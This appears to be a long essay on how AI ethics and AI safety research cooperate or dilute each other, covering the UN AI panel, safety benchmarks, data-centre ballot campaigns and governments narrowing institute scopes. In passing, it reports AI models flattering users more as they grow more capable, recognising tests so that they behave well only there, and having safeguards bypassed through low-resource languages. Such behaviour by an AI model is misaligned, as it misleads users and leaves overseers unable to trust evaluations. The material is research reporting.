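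Governments disagreed about how independent the AI panel should be when they negotiated it. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. Everyone wanted to keep the technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

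The panel can work fast because it does not have to consult governments. It published its brief on the Hugging Face breach two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The IPCC could not have done that, and a slower panel would be of little use for a technology that changes every few months. But the panel's work is checked less than the IPCC's. One volume of the last climate assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 publications. The current version of that volume is going through an eight-week expert review, which two more formal reviews will follow, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Seventh Assessment Report*. The AI panel's briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports, as Oweke notes, and governments gave the panel no rules of procedure.

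The AI panel could adopt some of the IPCC's safeguards without its delays. An IPCC committee reviews authors' declarations of interest. The AI panel's members also have to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Publishing the declarations and the amounts would take little time.

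The earlier *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is narrower and covers only the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Bengio chairs that project and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the report for its account of the evidence dilemma, so any agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

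Research communities can also work together on policy without a shared model or institution. Stix and Maas propose that AI researchers use an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people who disagree about principles set the dispute aside and agree on a particular action. They argue that this makes sense when the dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

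Proposals for joint work on AI include publication norms for research that people could misuse, rules on military AI, action against disinformation, and limits on systems that manipulate people. People with different concerns could support the same law against manipulation. One might want to protect today's consumers, while another fears that a future government could fix its own values in place for ever.

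Stix and Maas also use historical cases to argue that divided communities have less influence. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 left the field with an oversimplified image, whereas scientists who united against missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases support cooperation in general more than they support this particular method, because the opponents of missile defence seem to have shared many reasons as well as a goal.

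Baum and Barrett describe a related technique called "mainstreaming", which means attaching a neglected risk to a problem that already gets attention. Specialists in natural hazards used it in places where people cared more about economic development than about disasters. A campaigner might likewise present reserve hospital staff as a way to shorten ordinary waiting lists.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down without warning because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the wording is too loose, it may commit the parties to nothing, as when they agree only that developers should be "responsible".

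The method works least well when priorities conflict. Suppose AI ethics and AI safety groups both campaign for a new regulator, and the government gives it 20 inspectors. Somebody has to decide how many will audit lenders and how many will test AI agents for dangerous behaviour. The groups' agreement that the regulator should exist doesn't settle this, and their reasons for wanting it now support different answers.

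Even a single rule on releasing open-weight models could divide AI ethics and AI safety groups. Many people in AI ethics care that outsiders can inspect such models and adapt them to neglected languages, while many in AI safety worry that the developer can do almost nothing to stop misuse after release. Groups that expect this kind of conflict should agree in writing how to share money and staff before they start campaigning, and set a date to review the agreement.

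### A joint study

Languages with little training data would be a good subject for a joint study. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in these languages than in English. Ordinary answers are also worse. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". These failures would concern AI ethics researchers because speakers of these languages receive worse service, and AI safety researchers because any attacker with a translation program could use the languages to get round a safeguard.

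UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's November brief by the UN's innovation network, recommends tests that developers write with native speakers. The study could ask whether native speakers should write the training examples too. **Does a model improve more, on both safety and health advice, when native speakers write its examples than when software translates them from English?**

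The researchers would choose 12 languages and make three copies of the same open-weight model for each. They would train one copy on 5,000 examples by native speakers and another on 5,000 machine-translated examples about the same topics. The third copy would have no extra training, to show the starting point.

They would then give every copy three tests in its language, with 500 items in each:

- requests that it should refuse, with harmless substitutes for the most dangerous biological ones
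- health questions, which doctors who speak the language would grade without knowing which copy had answered
- harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, to check whether the copy refuses too much

If a copy fails about 30% of the items on a test, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points between two copies in one language. The researchers would therefore use the average gap across all 12 languages, which chance affects much less.

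The researchers would publish the standard for success before they started. The copies trained on native speakers' examples would need a failure rate at least 5 percentage points lower than the copies trained on machine-translated examples, on both the dangerous requests and the health questions. Their refusal rate on harmless requests could be at most 3 percentage points higher. Any other result would count as failure. If only the health answers improved, the two problems would probably need different remedies, and the two fields should probably work on them separately. If neither improved, developers could use machine translation and spend the native speakers' time on testing.

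## What can be lost when research scopes are widened or narrowed?

When AI ethics and AI safety researchers work together, each side gets the other's data and methods, but questions that only one side asks can disappear. This is called dilution, which happens when a research agenda loses focus, resources or standards of evidence because it is merged with or subordinated to another. Institutions can also cut subjects to concentrate on a few. People who care about the dropped subjects then depend on others to take them up.

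### Signs of dilution

Both communities complain of dilution, but the complaint is hard to assess unless the people making it say what they would expect to observe. Useful signs include:

- **A lost question.** An institute that began by asking whether people could lose control of AI stops publishing on the subject.
- **A falling share of staff or budget.** The absolute numbers matter too, because a bias team can double in size while its share of a fast-growing institute falls.
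- **A weaker standard of evidence.** Researchers repeat an ally's figure on water use or extinction that they would have checked if an opponent had used it.
- **Borrowed language.** A company describes a more capable model as a "safety" advance, or a ministry defends a military project as AI safety.

None of these is proof, since a question may disappear because somebody answered it, and a budget may shrink because the work got cheaper. Outsiders can check publications and budgets fairly easily, but an accusation about language usually involves guessing at motives.

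### AI safety and existential safety

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the term "AI safety" has obscured the question of human survival. In the mid-2010s it was hard to discuss extinction with other computer scientists, so people who worried about it talked about safety instead, which made the subject respectable. But "safety" normally means preventing acute harms, which happen at a particular time and place. By 2020 Critch had often heard people say that navigation in self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which makes sense only if "safety" is a code word for survival.

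Critch suggests reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, while pretending that extinction risk is ridiculous. The paper still makes sense, because its problems include how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. Critch sees this as partly a strength, since it attracted researchers who had no interest in extinction. But a laboratory could solve every problem of that kind without asking whether humanity would survive the result.

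*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats existential safety as a research aim of its own and examines how far 29 existing research directions would serve it. It also introduces the idea of "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. The technology need not be conscious or think like a person to meet this definition. Critch and Krueger warn that progress in any of the 29 directions could do harm if developers used the results without enough forethought.

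Existential safety also includes problems that ordinary safety work can miss. Suppose ten companies each build an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly. Each has solved an important safety problem, but competition could still push them to automate so much, so quickly, that nobody could stop the process. Critch and Krueger consider interactions among many people and many AI systems, as well as how one person controls one machine.

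A separate term for work on existential risk lets a donor ask how much of an "AI safety" budget is meant to prevent extinction. But the word "existential" may put off people whom "AI safety" brought in. Much of the work also fits both terms. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was an acute incident but also evidence about loss of control. The distinction is more useful for describing a project's aim than for dividing researchers into two professions.

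### Safety scores that follow general ability

A company can also report rising safety scores without doing any extra work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They define "safetywashing" as presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement.

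They first scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The resulting capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and negative if more capable models tend to rank lower on safety. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they count anything below 40% as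 low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used to study how people could oversee stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Bias when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
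| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the text does not contain the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could improve its scores on the first five benchmarks just by training a larger model in the usual way, but not its score on sycophancy, because the more capable models flattered users more.

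The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation.

Most of the bias tests measured something distinct from ability, while the tests for overseeing stronger AI, a favourite subject of safety researchers, mostly measured ability. These results count against the view that work on bias is what dilutes AI safety. Among the bias tests, the clear BBQ questions are an exception. The benchmark includes them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported performance on them as a safety result.

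With only 26 models, a correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 60%, so some of the "low" results are uncertain. Random numbers would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients even if it improved only because it was bigger. But the company shouldn't present that improvement as evidence that it worked harder on safety.

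Some later benchmarks better separate safety from general ability. In 2025 several of the same researchers released MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general ability. That correlation would not reveal whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often.

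### Alliances against data centres

On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. They passed 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 that favoured data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The measures passed included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and about half of all the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

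AI safety groups have never had this sort of support. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes what was then the largest AI safety protest in American history, which drew 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026. Six months earlier, hundreds had come to a single planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. The township imposed a moratorium and the developer withdrew.

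The obvious gain for AI safety is more supporters. Opponents of data centres could gain a reason to stay organised after a developer leaves town, and they have already begun to build national organisations. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an alliance whose members include groups that helped to pass at least 17 local moratoriums in North Carolina. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The ban would give residents a pause in construction and give unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups something to bargain with.

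#### McKibben's case for a common movement

The environmental writer McKibben made the fullest case for joining these causes in an October 2026 essay. It begins with data centres' pollution and demand for electricity, the threat to jobs, and the chance that AI kills most or all people. McKibben thinks these are reason enough to "pull the plug" on the technology, to the extent that people still can. A month earlier, McKibben had said that local resistance to data centres and the AI employees who spoke out had both helped create a political opening.

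The October essay also argues that AI takes away the struggle against human limits that gives life much of its meaning. McKibben had argued similarly in *The End of Nature* (1989) that once people had changed the weather, no place on Earth was independent of them, and that this was a loss even apart from the damage. One example in the essay is chatbots that produce fake *New Yorker* cartoons with a real cartoonist's signature. McKibben argues that people value drawing cartoons, not just having more of them. The summary of a republished version of the essay, *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (2026), concludes that people must make technology serve humanity or contain it, if they still can.

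These worries support the same demand but require different remedies. A data centre that used only wind power and recycled water would satisfy many environmentalists, but a company could still train a dangerous model there. Even if AI were perfectly safe and ran on clean power, it could still do the work that McKibben wants people to keep. The coalition can hold together while it asks companies to stop, but a company could divide it by offering to fix only one of the problems.

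Strains already exist between groups concerned about AI. The labour writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between Hollywood writers, communities that oppose data centres and researchers who study AI risk. Climate activists also disagree about many things, but they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming.

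#### The cost of weak arguments

Almost two-thirds of the speakers at the Howell meeting mentioned water. According to Understanding AI, this worry is greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with farms, factories or leisure. The complaint about electricity is stronger, since power companies sometimes pass the cost of new infrastructure on to all their customers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the November results to anger over bills and pollution, and to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. If the organisers' new allies use bad figures on water, companies can rebut those figures and ignore the complaints about bills and dirty air.

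Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but disputes many claims about data centres, thinks AI safety has even more to lose, because its supporters ask the public to take seriously an extraordinary claim about the future that nobody can easily check. If they make careless claims about data centres' water use, which anybody can look up, people have a reason to doubt everything else they say. Weak arguments may also attract supporters who don't mind them, and so lower the standard of debate. Masley is warning about what could happen, and knows of no AI safety group that spreads false figures about water use.

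Masley's claim that residents would usually allow data centres if they knew all the costs and benefits is less convincing. Someone can understand the water figures and still not want a large, noisy building nearby.

The alliance could also weaken support for regulating AI models. Masley fears that voters will see a ban on data centres as the toughest possible position on AI, and that politicians who support one will feel no pressure to regulate the models themselves. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* describes opposition to data centres as bipartisan but centred on costs, the environment and the size of the buildings. In a poll that Masley discusses, very few people who explained their opposition in their own words gave a reason related to AI safety. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the November votes as a mandate for preventing loss of control.

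The votes probably won't slow the most advanced AI much either. Narayanan, the computer scientist who withdrew the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, estimates that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The delay would be even shorter if the blocked data centres were built elsewhere. After one developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. Masley says that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and knows of no local ban that has stopped any of them. A national moratorium with strict export controls might have a much larger effect.

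Residents could also lose from the alliance. If a moratorium ends when Congress passes an AI law, construction could resume under a law that pleases AI safety groups by requiring safety tests for powerful models but does nothing about electricity bills or air pollution. Residents who join a national campaign should therefore insist that the moratorium last until a law addresses their complaints too.

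### Governments that narrowed their scope

#### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said its subjects would range from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to "the most extreme risks of all". In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He wrote that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks with security implications and matched what the public expected of such a body.

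The change also added work. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would test open and closed models from any country. Most fraud is far from a global catastrophe, so the new remit only partly shifted the focus from ordinary harms to catastrophic ones. It could even weaken research on loss of control if police work occupied the institute's best engineers. Kyle still included loss of control in his letter, though, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves".

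Responsibility for bias stayed with Kyle's department, which cited its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that reduce discrimination. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's priorities were the ones it had "always focussed on" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the institute, though the institute could have neglected part of its official remit from the start.

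Critics doubted that the department would fill the gap. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Birtwistle also warned that more scandals over biased systems, like those in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

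The UK's AI Security Institute had a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve AI for military use before it was ready. The vocabulary of safety would then be used to support a defence programme. Khlaaf did not cite a case in which the AI Security Institute had done this.

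#### The US risk framework

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Organisations use it voluntarily to find and manage the risks of their AI systems. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. It cited free speech and said that AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

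*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework never specifically mentions misinformation, so that part of the order had nothing to change. The order also did not mention bias testing. NIST could delete the framework's passages on workforce diversity and still keep "fair, with harmful bias managed" as one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It is unclear whether NIST would read the order so narrowly.

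The plan named no other body to take over the deleted subjects. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) advises companies they may have to add their own safeguards on these subjects, and notes that state and local rules will still apply. But the administration wanted to limit the states' power to make such rules. Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* reports critics' fear that the plan would push aside discussion of fairness and human rights.

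The practical effect so far may be small. In October 2026 a consultancy's guide for banks and insurers, Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), still used the original framework, including its section on fairness. One guide is weak evidence about the whole country. According to the guide, insurance regulators separately expect companies to test for unfair discrimination, so finance may be better protected than other industries.

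#### The EU's ranking of risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, prioritizes some risks without excluding others. AI companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of these apply to their model.

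The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. A legal argument for the move is that the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and a simple scoring program can discriminate too. But the Act's introduction mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of such models. Civil-rights groups, including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, objected that companies would treat the assessment of risks to rights as optional.

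Other parts of the Act cover discrimination more directly. Their rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending apply to the system that a bank or employer uses, which is often a better place to look for bias than the underlying model. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, in some cases until December 2027, while the duties on the most capable models had already begun to apply.

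#### The International AI Safety Report

The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The second, in February 2026, dropped all four as subjects. Bengio and colleagues say they focused on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other assessments, such as the UN panel's, which considers the broader concerns.

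This decision was more open than most, because the foreword announces the narrower scope and a footnote lists what was removed. The writers and advisers still include people from outside AI safety, such as Narayanan and Kasirzadeh. The report also covers more than catastrophes, including job losses, threats to human autonomy, and sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent.

Those images show why the boundary is hard to draw. They are a recorded harm, as bias is, and both can change as models improve. A new AI agent that screens job applicants could discriminate in ways that no older program did, and that discrimination would seem to be an emerging risk. The report's mandate came from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments recognised fairness and privacy as well as risks at the frontier. The narrower scope is defensible as a way to use limited time, but less so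 as a natural division between kinds of risk.

### Does it matter if somebody else covers the rest?

An organisation that drops a subject usually answers its critics by saying that another organisation covers it. Specialisation has advantages. Testing whether an AI agent can escape from a secure computer takes rare skills, and an institute that also has to study copyright and carbon emissions may do none of the three well. Medical research has separate institutes for cancer and infectious disease, and nobody takes this to mean that either is unimportant.

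| Decision | Subjects dropped or ranked lower | Who was to cover them |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | The technology department |
| US framework plan, 2025 | Misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion | Nobody named |
| EU code, 2025 | Discrimination and other risks to rights | The companies themselves, and separate rules on high-risk uses |
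| International report, 2026 | Bias, environment, privacy and copyright | The UN panel, among others |

The defence that another body covers the work holds only if that body has enough money. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. When it launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023, it offered up to £400,000, or 1/250 as much. The department's work on AI assurance had other funding, so the true gap is smaller. But the competition was already running while bias was still in the institute's remit, so pointing to it in 2025 did not replace any work the institute stopped doing.

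A group that takes over research another group has dropped needs similar access to models. The UK institute tests some companies' models before release. A university team with a small grant for fairness research has to wait until the model is public, when changing it is harder. More funding alone would not solve this, but the institute could share its access with outside bias researchers without making bias one of its own priorities.

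Narrowing a report's scope can also leave a gap before another body covers the dropped subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped its four subjects in February 2026, a month before the UN panel first met and five months before the panel published any findings. Five months is a short gap for an annual review, and the panel did then cover discrimination and surveillance. But it covered the environment thinly, and critics of that coverage have a stronger case now that the *International AI Safety Report* has left the subject out. The gap is more serious in the EU, where people who lose a job or are refused a loan because of a biased system may have to wait until 2027 for the rules meant to protect them.

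Even two well-funded bodies can miss a problem that lies outside both their scopes. Suppose a security institute tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English, and a fairness team tests how it treats loan applicants. If the model's safeguards failed in Tigrinya, neither would find out. Similarly, if a filter blocked biological questions, the security institute might record fewer dangerous answers without anyone noticing that doctors in poor countries had lost a source of advice. The two bodies can reduce this risk by exchanging staff and agreeing who tests what, which costs much less than a merger.

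The defence is therefore strongest for the *International AI Safety Report*, whose named successor has published on at least some of the missing subjects. It is weakest for the American plan, which named no successor. Kyle's letter named one but gave no budget or targets for it. A government that moves a subject elsewhere could publish a budget, targets and a start date for the new work, then ask an auditor a year later whether anyone has done the work.
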